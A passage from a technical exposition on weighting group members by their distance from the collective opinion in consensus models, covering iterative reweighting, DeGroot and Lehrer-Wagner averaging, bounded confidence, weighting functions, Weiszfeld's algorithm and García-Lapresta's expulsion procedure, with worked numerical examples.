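Leaving out one dissenter in group B does not remove the bloc's influence, because the other two still count toward the remaining average of 0.41. Removing all three would lower the average to 0.3, but fairness would then require removing all seven majority members when judging any of them, which would put their reference at 0.8. Each bloc would be 0.5 from its reference, so distance could no longer distinguish them.

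### When weights and the collective opinion depend on each other

If the reference is the collective opinion, there is a circularity. The weights depend on each member's distance from the collective opinion, which itself depends on the weights. The usual way to handle this is to start with some reference c₀, often the plain mean, and alternate between the two calculations:

w_i = w(|x_i − c_t|)

c_{t+1} = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i

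A *fixed point* is a value of c that this calculation returns unchanged. It is stable if repeating the calculation from nearby values leads back to it. In practice, a program stops when c barely changes from one repetition to the next.

For group B, with w = exp(−θd), a single number describes the whole process: the minority's joint influence share, s. The collective opinion is 0.3 + 0.5s, so the three dissenters are at a distance of 0.5(1 − s) and the seven others at a distance of 0.5s. The new share is the dissenters' total weight divided by everyone's:

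3 exp(−0.5θ(1 − s)) / [3 exp(−0.5θ(1 − s)) + 7 exp(−0.5θs)]

Dividing the top and bottom by the dissenters' weight leaves

new share = 1 / (1 + (7/3) exp(θ(0.5 − s)))

At a fixed point, the new share equals s. With θ = 5 and equal weights at the start, the calculation runs as follows:

| Pass | Minority's share | Collective opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 0.450 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.368 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 0.332 |
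| 3 | 4.6% | 0.323 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 0.321 |
| Fixed point | 4.1% | 0.321 |

Nobody changes their evaluation during these passes. The first pass reduces the minority's share, which moves the collective opinion towards the majority and further from the minority, so the next pass reduces the minority's share again. With the same formula and decay rate, a model that stops after one pass leaves the three dissenters with more than three times as much influence as one that continues to the fixed point. A description of such a model therefore needs to include the number of passes.

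With θ = 5, every starting point leads to the same result, but above a θ of about 7.4, different starting points can lead to different results. With θ = 10, the equation has two stable solutions, at s = 0.3% and s = 98%, and an unstable one at 64%. The slope of the formula at a solution is θs(1 − s). It is below 1 at the two outer solutions, so small deviations from them shrink with each pass, but it is 2.3 at the middle one, so deviations there grow.

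When the three members at 0.8 have 64% of the influence, the collective opinion is 0.62. A starting reference below 0.62 makes these three the dissenters, and one above it makes the seven members at 0.3 the dissenters. The mean (0.45), the median (0.3) and the centre of two equal clusters (0.55) are all below 0.62, so they lead to the majority's solution. Starting from a leader at 0.8 leads to the minority's solution, in which the three members have 98% of the influence and the collective opinion is 0.79.

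Both solutions satisfy the fixed-point equation, so the starting reference determines which one the model reaches. A group could easily mistake that reference for a technical detail. The group can avoid the problem by calculating the weights once, for example from an unweighted median, or by using only the distances between members, as Davis's formula does, but neither method shows that the more distant bloc is wrong.

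### Consensus through mutual respect

So far, each member has had one weight for the whole group. In an older family of models, each member assigns their own weights to everyone. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the best-known version in 1974. In each round, as Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, explains, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, and the weights stay constant. If w_ik is the weight that member i gives to member k, and each member's weights add up to 1, then

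new x_i = Σ w_ik x_k

In Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's 1981 theory of rational consensus, members average one another's opinions using weights that express respect for the others' expertise, so they can respect someone who disagrees with them strongly. Repeated averaging brings everyone to the same opinion if there is a "chain of respect" from each member to every other and at least one member gives some weight to themselves. Two members who ignore each other can still converge if each gives weight to a third member who gives weight to both.

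Martini (2011), in *Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees*, shows how consensus can fail in a group of four that splits into two pairs. Members 1 and 2 give weight only to themselves and each other, and so do members 3 and 4. Each pair reaches its own agreement, but if the two agreements differ, further rounds will not bring them together. The chain is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, because a group also converges if everybody gives some weight to a leader who gives weight to nobody else. Everyone then ends up with the leader's opinion.

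Lehrer and Wagner argue that refusing to average is dogmatic because it gives everyone else a weight of zero. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reply that this argument applies only to people who have already accepted the model. They also doubt that the averaging should be repeated. After the first round, members have already taken the others' views into account, and the only new information is that the others have changed their opinions. Averaging again risks counting the same evidence twice and rewards stubbornness.

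Members can gain a lot of influence by giving most of their weight to themselves. Suppose four members of group A give everyone a weight of 0.2, but the member at 1.0 keeps 0.9 and gives the others 0.025 each. That member ends up with two thirds of the influence, and the group converges on 0.83. Martini and his co-authors find this easier to defend when friends choose a restaurant than when experts estimate a fact. Reluctance to move may show how much the choice matters to someone, but it does not make an estimate more accurate. *Right decisions or happy decision‐makers?*, which recommends Lehrer and Wagner's model for many group decisions, also acknowledges that a popular decision can be incorrect.

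### Respect derived from closeness

In 2006, Regan, Colyvan and Markovchick-Nicholls adapted the model for a group that was choosing criteria for selecting urban open spaces in a Californian conservation project. As Martini recounts, they considered it impractical to ask all members to rate one another. Members might also have assigned weights strategically, or resented having to put a number on their respect for colleagues. Regan and her co-authors therefore calculated the weights from the evaluations themselves:

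w_ik = (1 − |x_i − x_k|) / Σ_j (1 − |x_i − x_j|)

Members give the most weight to themselves and anyone who agrees with them exactly, and less to others the further away their opinions are. This prevents the stubborn member in the previous example from choosing a high weight for themselves. But it makes the weights reflect similarity of opinion instead of respect for expertise. Martini and his co-authors think the formula fits disagreements about values particularly well, where a weight can express how much someone shares your priorities.

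If the weights stay the same in every round, it is possible to calculate the final influence shares without running the rounds. Let r_i be member i's total closeness, the sum of 1 − |x_i − x_k| over all members k, including i. Multiplying each member's new opinion by r_i and adding up gives

Σ r_i (new x_i) = Σ_i Σ_k (1 − |x_i − x_k|) x_k = Σ r_k x_k

The last step works because closeness is mutual. The sum Σ r_i x_i, where r_i is member i's total closeness and x_i is their opinion, therefore never changes. When everyone agrees, their common opinion must be Σ r_i x_i / Σ r_i, so each member's share of influence is their total closeness divided by the sum of everyone's total closeness.

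In group A, the totals are 4.0, 4.3, 4.3, 4.2 and 3.0. The member at 1.0 has 15.2% of the influence, and the group converges on 0.577. Davis's formula with θ = 1 gave almost the same figures, 15.5% and 0.578. Both formulas add up a member's closeness to others, but Davis's makes closeness fall exponentially with distance and excludes the member's closeness to themselves. In group B, the minority's share falls from 30% to 24.7%, and repeated rounds do not reduce it further. This reduction is much smaller than in the circular calculation, where each pass computes new weights from a reference that has moved.

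On a 0–1 scale, these weights are zero only between a member at 0 and a member at 1. Such a pair can still converge through a member whose opinion is in between. If every member is at either 0 or 1, nobody connects the two sides and they never agree.

### Ignoring distant members altogether

In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's *bounded confidence* model (2002), members in each round adopt the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of their own, including their own, and ignore the rest. In Martini's example, a negotiator who wants a 10% cut in emissions and has a tolerance of two percentage points would take account of a proposal for 8.5% but not one for 5%. Unlike in DeGroot's model, the weights change as opinions move, so two members who initially ignore each other may start listening to each other later.

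In Group A, whether the outlier joins the others can depend on one member in between. With ε = 0.2, the four members from 0.4 to 0.6 meet at 0.5 after one round, and the member at 1.0 never moves. With ε = 0.4, the members at 0.6 and 1.0 are just close enough to influence each other. After one round, the opinions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. All five members are now within 0.4 of each other, and the next round brings them to 0.58. If the member at 0.6 had started at 0.5, the outlier would have remained isolated even with ε = 0.4.

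This model measures distance from each member's own opinion, so the distance between two members is the same for both. In group B, with any ε below 0.5, the three and the seven ignore each other, and neither bloc is *the* dissenting one. Hegselmann and Krause found that, depending on ε, groups can end in consensus, in two camps or in many fragments. That is a plausible way for opinions to develop, but a committee that ends in camps or fragments still lacks the single decision it needs.

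In Dong and Zhou's model, members negotiate in pairs, and links between them form or break as their opinions move. Two members lose their link if they are at least ε apart and gain one if they are closer than a second, smaller limit. The number of links determines a member's weight, on the assumption that people are more convincing if more colleagues support them. If everyone in group B starts with a link to everyone else and ε is 0.4, each of the seven members in the majority keeps six links and each of the three in the minority keeps two. The minority's share is then 6 out of 48, or 12.5%, which is also the limit that Davis's formula approaches as θ grows. A lone dissenter would keep no links and so have no weight.

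## Formulas that turn distance into weight

Hegselmann and Krause's model gives full weight to opinions within a distance ε and none to those beyond it, whereas Davis's formula lowers a member's weight gradually. A *weighting function*, w(d), turns a distance d into a weight, and a group can choose it separately from the reference point. Group A, with ratings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, illustrates how much the choice of function matters. Its members are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.4 away from their mean of 0.6.

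### Cut-offs and straight lines

A *cut-off* gives members full weight up to a distance T and none beyond it:

w(d) = 1 if d ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

The graph of a cut-off is a flat line with a vertical drop at T. Palomares and colleagues describe a related measure among the existing ways of handling non-cooperation, which is to discard the preferences of members who do not contribute to consensus. In group A, a cut-off at 0.3 removes only the member at 1.0, and the other four average 0.50.

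Their own model reduces weights in proportion to distance instead:

w(d) = 1 − d / d_max

Here d_max is the distance of the furthest member, so the weight falls linearly from 1 at the reference point to 0 at that member. The model applies the reduction only to members it classes as non-cooperative, and can repeat it in later rounds. Applying the formula to everyone in group A would give weights of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 0, and a collective opinion of 1.55 / 3 = 0.517.

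A linear formula can also reach zero at a fixed distance. On a 0–1 scale, w(d) = 1 − d reaches zero only at the full length of the scale. Group A's weights are then 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 0.6, which leaves the outlier with 14.3% of the influence. *Consistency and Consensus Driven for Hesitant Fuzzy Linguistic Decision Making* (2021) likewise makes weights proportional to a similarity score, so the furthest member doesn't automatically get zero weight.

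### Curves that never reach zero

The exponential, w(d) = exp(−θd), falls steeply from 1 at the reference point and then flattens. Each equal step in distance removes the same fraction of the remaining weight, which is 39% per 0.1 when θ = 5. Davis's model uses this curve, and experiments with real groups support it for some kinds of task, although the model adds up one exponential term for each of the other members. When distance is measured from the mean, group A's weights are 0.37, 0.61, 0.61, 1 and 0.14, and the collective opinion is 0.548.

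The Gaussian is the right-hand half of a bell curve:

w(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian curve is almost flat near the reference point, steepest at d = σ, and close to zero a few σ away. Statisticians use the same shape, called Welsch weights, to limit the effect of outliers when they fit a line to data. With σ = 0.2, group A's outlier gets a weight of 0.14, the same as under the exponential with θ = 5, but the members at 0.5 get 0.88 instead of 0.61.

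In the model of Tundjungsari and colleagues, members within a *tolerance* t of the reference point keep full weight, so the weight curve is exactly flat there. Beyond t, a member at distance d has weight exp(−θ(d − t)). Palomares and colleagues also use a tolerance, 0.02 in the Jaén example, but it does not affect the weights. It only exempts members that close to the collective opinion from the moderator's requests to move.

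### Dividing by distance

The reciprocal rule, w(d) = 1/d, halves a member's weight whenever the distance doubles. The weight grows without limit as d approaches zero. The rule fails in group A because the member at 0.6 is exactly on the mean, and 1/0 is undefined. Measuring from the median would not help, because in a group with an odd number of members the median is always some member's evaluation.

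The usual repair is to add a small positive constant ε to the distance:

w(d) = 1 / (ε + d)

Dylan Zongmin Liu uses this formula in a later revision of the 2021 preprint *Double Fuzzy Probabilistic Interval Linguistic Term Sets* to weight experts by their distance from the collective estimate. Liu adopted it because a larger distance should lower an expert's weight, not raise it.

The constant ε prevents division by zero, but it also determines how much influence a member at the reference point has. With ε = 0.01, the member at 0.6 has a weight of 100 and the two members at 0.5 have 9.1 each. The member at 0.6 then has 80% of the influence, although these two are only 0.1 further from the mean. With ε = 0.001, that share rises to 97%.

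| Rule, with distances from the mean of 0.6 | Share of the member at 0.6 | Share of the outlier at 1.0 | Collective opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.600 |
| Cut-off at 0.3 | 25.0% | 0% | 0.500 |
| Linear, to the furthest member | 33.3% | 0% | 0.517 |
| Linear, to the length of the scale | 23.8% | 14.3% | 0.576 |
| Exponential, θ = 5 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 0.548 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 28.5% | 3.9% | 0.531 |
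| Tolerance of 0.1, then θ = 5 | 26.1% | 5.8% | 0.539 |
| Reciprocal, ε = 0.1 | 39.5% | 7.9% | 0.566 |
| Reciprocal, ε = 0.01 | 79.8% | 1.9% | 0.586 |

In the last row, the outlier has lost nine tenths of their original share, yet the collective opinion has barely moved from the plain mean. This is because the outlier pulled the mean up to 0.6, and the rule then gives most of the weight to the member at that value. The exponential has a milder form of the same problem. It leaves the outlier a smaller share than the tolerance rule does (5.0% against 5.8%) but produces a higher collective opinion, because its sharp peak at zero distance gives the member at 0.6 more weight than either of the two at 0.5. Discussions of these formulas tend to concentrate on how they weight the dissenter, but in a small group, how they weight the members near the mean can matter just as much.

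Measuring distances from the median instead removes most of the problem. With a median of 0.5, the exponential formula with θ = 5 gives 0.512, and the reciprocal formula with ε = 0.01 gives 0.504.

### Experts who weight one another by distance

In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) use the reciprocal of distance to weight experts' forecasts of an uncertain event. As in DeGroot's model, each expert repeatedly averages everyone's forecasts, but here each forecast's weight is proportional to 1/(ε + its distance from the expert's own current forecast), so the weights change every round. In their example, three experts put the probability of an outcome at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2. With ε = 0.01, the expert at 0.9 initially gives 97.5% of the weight to their own forecast, because its distance from itself is zero. After one round, that forecast drops only to 0.881.

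The forecasts still converge. Because ε + distance is always finite, every expert gives every other expert some weight, and Carvalho and Larson prove that this is enough for consensus from any starting point. The weights become equal as the forecasts approach each other. The three experts end at 0.3175, below the plain average of 0.3833, so the lone high forecast loses some but not all of its influence.

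Their justification for discounting distant forecasts comes from the *quadratic scoring rule*, which pays forecasters according to what then happens and rewards honesty. If an expert believes the probabilities are p_k and considers a forecast q_k, the score they expect it to earn is

Σ p_k² − Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Each expert therefore expects a colleague's forecast to be worse the further it is from their own. That explains why the weights should fall with distance, but not why they should follow the reciprocal formula, since the exponential and Gaussian formulas rank colleagues in the same order. The argument also rests entirely on the expert's own beliefs, so an expert who is badly wrong will expect accurate colleagues to score poorly.

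Carvalho and Larson also describe a 1986 proposal by Barlow and co-authors to make each expert's weight inversely proportional to the distance to the *most distant* other opinion. They object that a single distant opinion can then greatly reduce the weights of an accurate majority. Group A shows a related problem if the plain gap is used instead of Barlow and co-authors' measure of distance between probability distributions. The members at 0.4 and 1.0 are each furthest from the other, 0.6 apart, so they get the same weight even though only one of them is the outlier.

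### Overlap instead of distance

Experts often give a range instead of a single number. Hsu and Chen (1996), in *Aggregation of fuzzy opinions under group decision making*, ask each expert for two ranges, one that contains every possible value and a narrower one for the most likely values. The two ranges form a *trapezoidal fuzzy number*, written (a, b, c, d). Its graph rises from 0 at a to 1 at b, stays at 1 until c, and falls back to 0 at d.

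The similarity of two experts is the area their trapezoids share, divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for identical estimates and 0 for estimates that do not overlap. An expert's weight is their average similarity to the others, and dividing by the sum of these averages gives the influence shares. Hsu and Chen work through a case with three experts:

| Expert | Estimate | Average similarity to the others | Influence share |
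|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.455 | 28.8% |
| 2 | (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5) | 0.610 | 38.6% |
| 3 | (2, 2.5, 4, 6) | 0.515 | 32.6% |

Expert 2's estimate lies between the other two and overlaps well with both. The combined estimate, (1.519, 2.356, 3.519, 5.038), is the average of the three trapezoids weighted by these shares. Hsu and Chen state that the method gives less weight to an estimate far from the others.

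Unlike distance, overlap stops changing once two estimates no longer touch. If the members of group A each gave a range of 0.1 on either side of their rating, the member at 1.0 would overlap with nobody and have a weight of zero. That member's weight would still be zero with a rating of 0.9. Overlap also favors vague experts over precise ones, because a wide range can overlap with more of the others.

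However, Hsu and Chen do not let the formula override such an expert, because they require all the estimates to overlap before anyone combines them. Their example is a pair of experts at (1, 2, 3, 4) and (7, 8, 9, 10), for whom any compromise between 4 and 7 would be unacceptable to both. These experts have to resume their discussion or find new information first. The weighting therefore applies only to disagreements that are already fairly small. Later models that use similarity weights without this condition can also apply them to larger disagreements.

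The method also lets a group recognise expertise separately. Each expert has an importance share, and the final share is a mixture of the two:

final share = β × importance share + (1 − β) × similarity share

In the second version of the example, the three experts have importance shares of 42%, 25% and 33%. With a β of 0.4, their final shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, so expert 1's greater importance almost exactly offsets the penalty for being at the edge of the group.

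### Weights as the solution to a minimisation problem

Hsu and Chen proposed a plausible formula and then checked its properties, whereas Hsuan-Shih Lee started from a criterion. In *Aggregation of fuzzy opinions under group decision making environment*, Lee (2001) defined the optimal consensus as the one with the smallest weighted sum of dissimilarities from the members' opinions, and proposed an iterative algorithm to approximate it. Lee's 2002 journal article on optimal consensus uses the same kind of criterion, according to *An Optimization Model of the Acceptable Consensus and Its Economic Significance*. The approach remains in use. El Alaoui, Ben-Azza and El Yassini (2018) minimise weighted disagreement in *Optimal weighting method for interval-valued intuitionistic fuzzy opinions*, and *Fuzzy Multi-Attribute Group Decision-Making Method Based on Weight Optimization Models* (2025) finds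 experts' weights by minimising the total difference between their evaluations and the overall one.

The simplest criterion of this kind is to minimize Σ w_i d_i, with the reference point fixed and the weights adding up to 1. The solution is absurd because it gives all the weight to the closest member, since moving weight from anyone else to that member always lowers the sum. In group A, the member at 0.6 would decide alone.

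*An Optimization Model of the Acceptable Consensus and Its Economic Significance* proves a version of this result. Its model adds up signed deviations from the consensus opinion, so those above and below it can cancel out, and equal weights are optimal when they cancel exactly. When all members are on the same side of the consensus opinion, an optimal solution gives the closest member a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The paper also treats the weights as rates at which a moderator compensates members for changing their opinions, so under this solution only the closest member receives any payment.

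To avoid this, the criterion has to make concentrated weights costly. One way is to square the weights and minimise

Σ w_i² d_i, with Σ w_i = 1

At the minimum, shifting a tiny amount of weight from one member to another must leave the sum unchanged, so the derivative of w_i² d_i with respect to w_i, which is 2 w_i d_i, must be the same for every member. This makes w_i proportional to 1/d_i, which is the reciprocal rule. When a member is at distance zero, the minimum is zero and that member gets all the weight, so the formula's failure in group A comes from the criterion itself. Adding ε to every distance in the criterion gives the usual fix.

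The square can be replaced by any power m greater than 1. Minimising Σ w_i^m d_i makes the weights proportional to d_i raised to the power −1/(m − 1). With m = 3, a member four times as far away has half the weight, instead of a quarter with m = 2. As m grows, the weights approach equality.

The exponential comes from a different way of spreading the weights. The *entropy* of a set of weights, −Σ w_i ln w_i, is highest when they are all equal and zero when one member has everything. Subtracting a multiple of it from the weighted distance gives the criterion

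Σ w_i d_i + (1/θ) Σ w_i ln w_i, with Σ w_i = 1

The derivative with respect to w_i is d_i + (1/θ)(ln w_i + 1). Setting it equal to the same constant k for every member and solving for w_i gives

w_i = exp(θk − 1) × exp(−θ d_i)

The first factor is the same for everyone, so w_i is proportional to exp(−θd_i). The decay rate θ can now also be read as the penalty on distance relative to the penalty on inequality. As θ rises from near zero to very large values, the weights go from almost equal to almost entirely on the closest member. For group A with θ = 5, the criterion has a value of 0 if the member at 0.6 decides alone, −0.162 with equal weights, and −0.200 with the exponential weights.

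Small changes to the criterion produce other formulas in the family. Squaring the distances turns the exponential into the Gaussian. Replacing the entropy term with a multiple of Σ w_i² gives weights that fall linearly with distance until they reach zero, and for group A a multiple of 0.6 reproduces the linear rule exactly. Almost any decreasing curve is optimal by some criterion, so calling weights "optimal" means little without a reason to use that criterion. All of these criteria also assume that giving weight to a distant opinion is bad for the group, which a dissenter would dispute.

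There is another weakness when the collective opinion c can vary along with the weights. The sum Σ w_i² |x_i − c| is zero whenever c equals one member's evaluation and that member has all the weight. Group A therefore has four equally good solutions, at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and the one at 1.0 gives the outlier all the weight. Adding ε = 0.01 to each distance makes 0.5 the best solution, which is the only rating that two members share.

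### Repeated reciprocal weighting and the geometric median

One pass of the reciprocal rule left group A's collective opinion at 0.586. Recalculating the weights with that value as the new reference point, still with ε = 0.01, gives 0.569. Further passes give 0.552 and 0.538, and the opinion eventually settles at about 0.509, close to the median.

This calculation, without the ε, is *Weiszfeld's algorithm*. It finds the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance from a given set of points. This point extends the ordinary median to evaluations with several entries. If x_i are the evaluations and c_t is the current reference point, one step is

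c_{t+1} = Σ (x_i / |x_i − c_t|) / Σ (1 / |x_i − c_t|)

*Weiszfeld's Method* (Beck and Sabach, 2014) recounts the method's history. Endre Weiszfeld was 16 and living in Hungary when he published it in 1937 as part of a proof. He later recalled that he did not know the word "algorithm" at the time. Other mathematicians reinvented the method at least three times between 1958 and 1963. When one of them, Harold Kuhn, presented it in Budapest, a listener went to the blackboard and wrote "VAZSONYI", the name Weiszfeld had since adopted.

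Each step solves an easier problem than the original one. It finds the point that minimises

Σ |x_i − c|² / |x_i − c_t|

The distances in the denominator come from the previous step, so the weights are fixed, and a sum of squares with fixed weights is smallest at the weighted mean. Beck and Sabach show that the total distance falls with every step until the method reaches a point that it no longer changes. In group A, the total distance is 0.8 from the mean and 0.7 from the median.

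Weiszfeld overlooked the division by zero. Kuhn and Robert Kuenne pointed out in 1962 that the method breaks down if a step lands exactly on a data point, even one that is not the solution. Group A's mean is such a point. Several later versions differ from the original only in how they handle this case.

The geometric median resists extreme opinions well. R Documentation's manual page *Weiszfeld* illustrates this with three points in a plane, (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). They could represent three members who each evaluate two options. The mean is (0, 0.33) and the geometric median is (0, 0.58). If the third member moves from (0, 1) to (0, 100), the mean rises to (0, 33.3) but the geometric median does not move.

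This justifies the reciprocal rule much better than a single pass from the mean does. Repeating the rule until the result settles gives a clearly defined reference point that one extreme member cannot pull away. But a group that wants the median of single numbers can sort them, so the algorithm is worth using only when each evaluation has several entries.

### How hard a member pulls

Weight alone does not determine how far a member moves the collective opinion, because a distant member with a small weight can still have a large effect. For a fixed reference point r,

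c − r = Σ w_i (x_i − r) / Σ w_i

Each member contributes their weight times their distance to the top of this fraction. Call this product the member's *pull*:

pull(d) = w(d) × d

With equal weights, a member's pull grows in proportion to distance. With the reciprocal rule, every member's pull is 1 at any distance, so the pulls balance at the median, where there are as many members on one side as on the other.

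The exponential pull, d × exp(−θd), rises and then falls as the distance d grows. Its derivative is (1 − θd) exp(−θd), which is zero at d = 1/θ. With θ = 5, the peak is at a distance of 0.2. In group A, the member at 0.4 is 0.2 below the mean and pulls down with a strength of 0.074, while the outlier, twice as far from the mean, pulls up with a strength of only 0.054.

Under the linear rule, the pull is d − d²/d_max. It peaks halfway to the furthest member, where the derivative, 1 − 2d/d_max, is zero. In group A, this is again at a distance of 0.2. The outlier is at d_max, so its pull is zero. This calculation holds d_max constant, so it applies to a member who moves while somebody else remains the furthest away. The Gaussian pull peaks at σ. With a tolerance, the peak is at t or 1/θ, whichever is larger.

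Beyond the peak, moving further away reduces a member's effect, which anyone trying to manipulate the result could exploit. In a small group, the actual shift peaks at a slightly greater distance than the pull, because a more distant member also adds less to the total weight in the denominator. If four members are exactly on the reference point and θ = 5, a fifth has the most effect at a distance of 0.217 instead of 0.2.

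How pull changes with distance also determines whether repeated weighting can have more than one outcome. The calculation stops at a point where the pulls from above and below are equal. If pull always grows with distance, as it does with equal weights and with 1/(ε + d), there is only one such point, because moving the reference up strengthens every downward pull and weakens every upward one. If pull peaks at some distance and then falls, a bloc's pull can weaken as it gets farther away, and there can be several such points.

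In group B, with seven members at 0.3 and three at 0.8, a member's pull under the exponential with θ = 10 peaks at a distance of 0.1, far less than the 0.5 between the blocs. At a reference of 0.62, each of the three is 0.18 away and pulls more than twice as hard as each of the seven, who are 0.32 away. The three therefore balance the seven at this point, which is the unstable solution that separates the majority's outcome from the minority's. The reciprocal rule with a small ε leads to a result near 0.3 from any starting point.

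### Properties to check before choosing a formula

| Rule | Shares change with the unit | A weight can be zero | Sudden jump | Pull is greatest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | yes | yes | yes | T |
| Linear, to the furthest member | no | always, for the furthest | no | d_max / 2 |
| 1/d | no | no | no | constant |
| 1/(ε + d) | yes | no | no | no peak, approaches 1 |
| Exponential | yes | no | no | 1/θ |
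| Gaussian | yes | no | no | σ |
| Tolerance, then exponential | yes | no | no | t or 1/θ, whichever is larger |

Any rule with a constant measured in scale points, such as a cut-off or ε, gives weights that depend on the unit. This is easy to miss with ε because it looks like a technical detail. If group A rated from 0 to 100 and a program kept ε at 0.01, the share of the member on the mean would rise from 80% to 99.7%. The plain reciprocal and the linear rule don't depend on the unit, because multiplying every distance by 100 leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

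A weight that never reaches zero can still be negligible, so a group that wants every member to count needs a minimum weight. Hsu and Chen's mixture provides one if β is above zero, since every member has some importance. With equal importance and β = 0.4, every member of a group of five has at least 8% of the influence. For group A, combining this with the linear rule raises the outlier's share from 0 to 8% and the collective opinion from 0.517 to 0.55. On scales without an upper limit, such as damages, a minimum weight allows a sufficiently extreme figure to move the result by any amount, because its pull grows with distance again once the weight stops falling.

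A jump means that a tiny change in one evaluation can cause a large change in the result. Suppose the outlier in group A had rated the proposal at 0.87. The collective opinion would be the mean of all the ratings, 0.574, because the outlier's distance from it, 0.296, is just inside a cut-off of 0.3. At 0.88, the distance is 0.304, so the outlier is excluded and the collective opinion falls to 0.50. Raising the rating by 0.01 would therefore lower the result by 0.074. Rounding or a typing error could have the same effect.

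The linear rule has no jump of this kind, but when applied to the whole group it always gives at least one member a weight of zero, however small the disagreement. If four members rate a proposal at 0.50 and the fifth at 0.51, the fifth is the furthest from the mean and has no influence. In group B, the three dissenters are equally far from the mean, so they all have a weight of zero and the collective opinion is the majority's 0.3. With two blocs of equal size, everyone is at the maximum distance, so every weight is zero and the formula gives no result.

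## Weighting members by their contribution to agreement

A group can also weight each member by how the group's agreement changes when that member is removed. In group A, with ratings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, the pairwise consensus degree κ₂ is 0.74. It rises to 0.90 without the member at 1.0 and falls to 0.68 without either member at 0.5. The members at 0.4 and 0.6 are both 0.1 from the median, so any formula based on that distance gives them the same weight. But κ₂ falls to 0.73 without the member at 0.4 and to 0.70 without the member at 0.6, who is closer to the member at 1.0.

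### García-Lapresta's expulsion procedure

García-Lapresta (2008), in *Favoring Consensus and Penalizing Disagreement in Group Decision Making*, proposed a procedure that derives weights from such effects. Members sort every option into one of a fixed set of verbal categories, such as "poor", "acceptable" and "good", each with a numerical score. An aggregation operator, such as the mean or the median, combines the members' scores for each option into a collective score. With several options, member i's distance from the collective scores, d_i, can be measured as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores, divided by the largest possible distance so that it lies between 0 and 1.

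The agreement within a subset I of the members is 1 minus their average distance:

M(I) = 1 − (1/|I|) Σ d_i, summed over the members of I

Here |I| is the number of members in I, and an empty subset has an agreement of 0. A member's index is the average change in agreement when that member joins a subset of the others:

w_i = Σ [M(I ∪ {i}) − M(I)] / 2^(n−1), summed over all subsets I without i

The procedure removes every member whose index is zero or negative, recalculates the collective scores from the remaining members and starts again. Once all the remaining indices are positive, they become the members' weights in the final ranking of the options.

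Group A's ratings can serve as scores for a single option, with the mean as the operator. The other four members form 16 subsets. When the member at 1.0 joins the empty subset, agreement rises from 0 to 0.6. Joining each of the other 15 lowers agreement, and these decreases total 1.56. The member's index is therefore (0.6 − 1.56) / 16 = −0.06, and the procedure expels this member.

| Member | Distance from the mean | Index, round 1 | Index, round 2 | Final share |
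|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.090 | 18.9% |
| 0.5 (each of two) | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 31.1% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.090 | 18.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.060 | expelled | 0% |

The collective opinion is 0.5. In group B, the procedure expels all three dissenters in the first round, and the result is the majority's 0.3.

Expulsion avoids negative weights, which would make a high rating lower the collective opinion. If group A kept −0.06 as the outlier's weight, for example, the collective opinion would be 0.42. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) makes the same objection for public votes, where a negatively weighted "yes" could turn a majority into a minority. Voters with negative weights would also have a reason to misreport their preferences. According to the paper, negative weights may still make sense for estimating a quantity,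 or in automated systems where answers can be assumed to be sincere.

### A straight line with a moving end point

The index does not require going through the subsets one by one. Let a_i = 1 − d_i be member i's closeness to the collective opinion, and b_i the average closeness of the others. Joining a subset of s members changes its agreement by the gap between a_i and the subset's average closeness, divided by s + 1. Across all subsets of the same size, the average closeness is b_i. Adding up all sizes gives

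w_i = [a_i + K(a_i − b_i)] / 2^(n−1), with K = (2^n − 1)/n − 1

For five members, K is 5.2. The outlier in group A has a_i = 0.6 and b_i = 0.9, which again gives −0.06.

Two members at the same distance from the collective opinion therefore always get the same index. Within a round, the index also falls linearly with distance. In group A, it goes from 0.128 at the mean to zero at a distance of 0.272. This makes one round of the procedure a version of the linear weighting rule, except that the distance at which weight reaches zero depends on how far the other members are from the collective opinion.

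That distance also depends on the size of the group. If the average distance is 0.16, as in group A, the index reaches zero at these distances:

| Members | Distance at which the index is zero |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.272 |
| 10 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.160 |

A member always raises agreement by joining the empty subset. This is one of four possible subsets of the other members in a group of three, but one of 524,288 in a group of twenty, so its effect almost disappears in large groups. The procedure then expels nearly everyone who is further from the collective opinion than average.

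In any group whose distances differ, some members are further away than average, so repeatedly expelling those members can remove most of a large group even if it has no outliers. Suppose 21 members have ratings evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The first round expels the ten members below 0.25 or above 0.75. The second expels six of the remaining eleven, leaving the five from 0.4 to 0.6 to make the decision. Their collective opinion is 0.5, the same as the mean of all 21.

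### Chains of expulsions

Expelling one member changes the collective opinion, which can lead to another member's expulsion. Suppose five members rate a proposal at 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.3, and the member at 0.5 is closest to it and has the highest index, 0.115. The procedure expels the member at 1, whose index is −0.119. The mean then drops to 0.125, the index of the member at 0.5 falls to −0.008, and the procedure expels that member too. The final collective opinion is 0, which excludes the rating of the member who contributed most to agreement in the first round.

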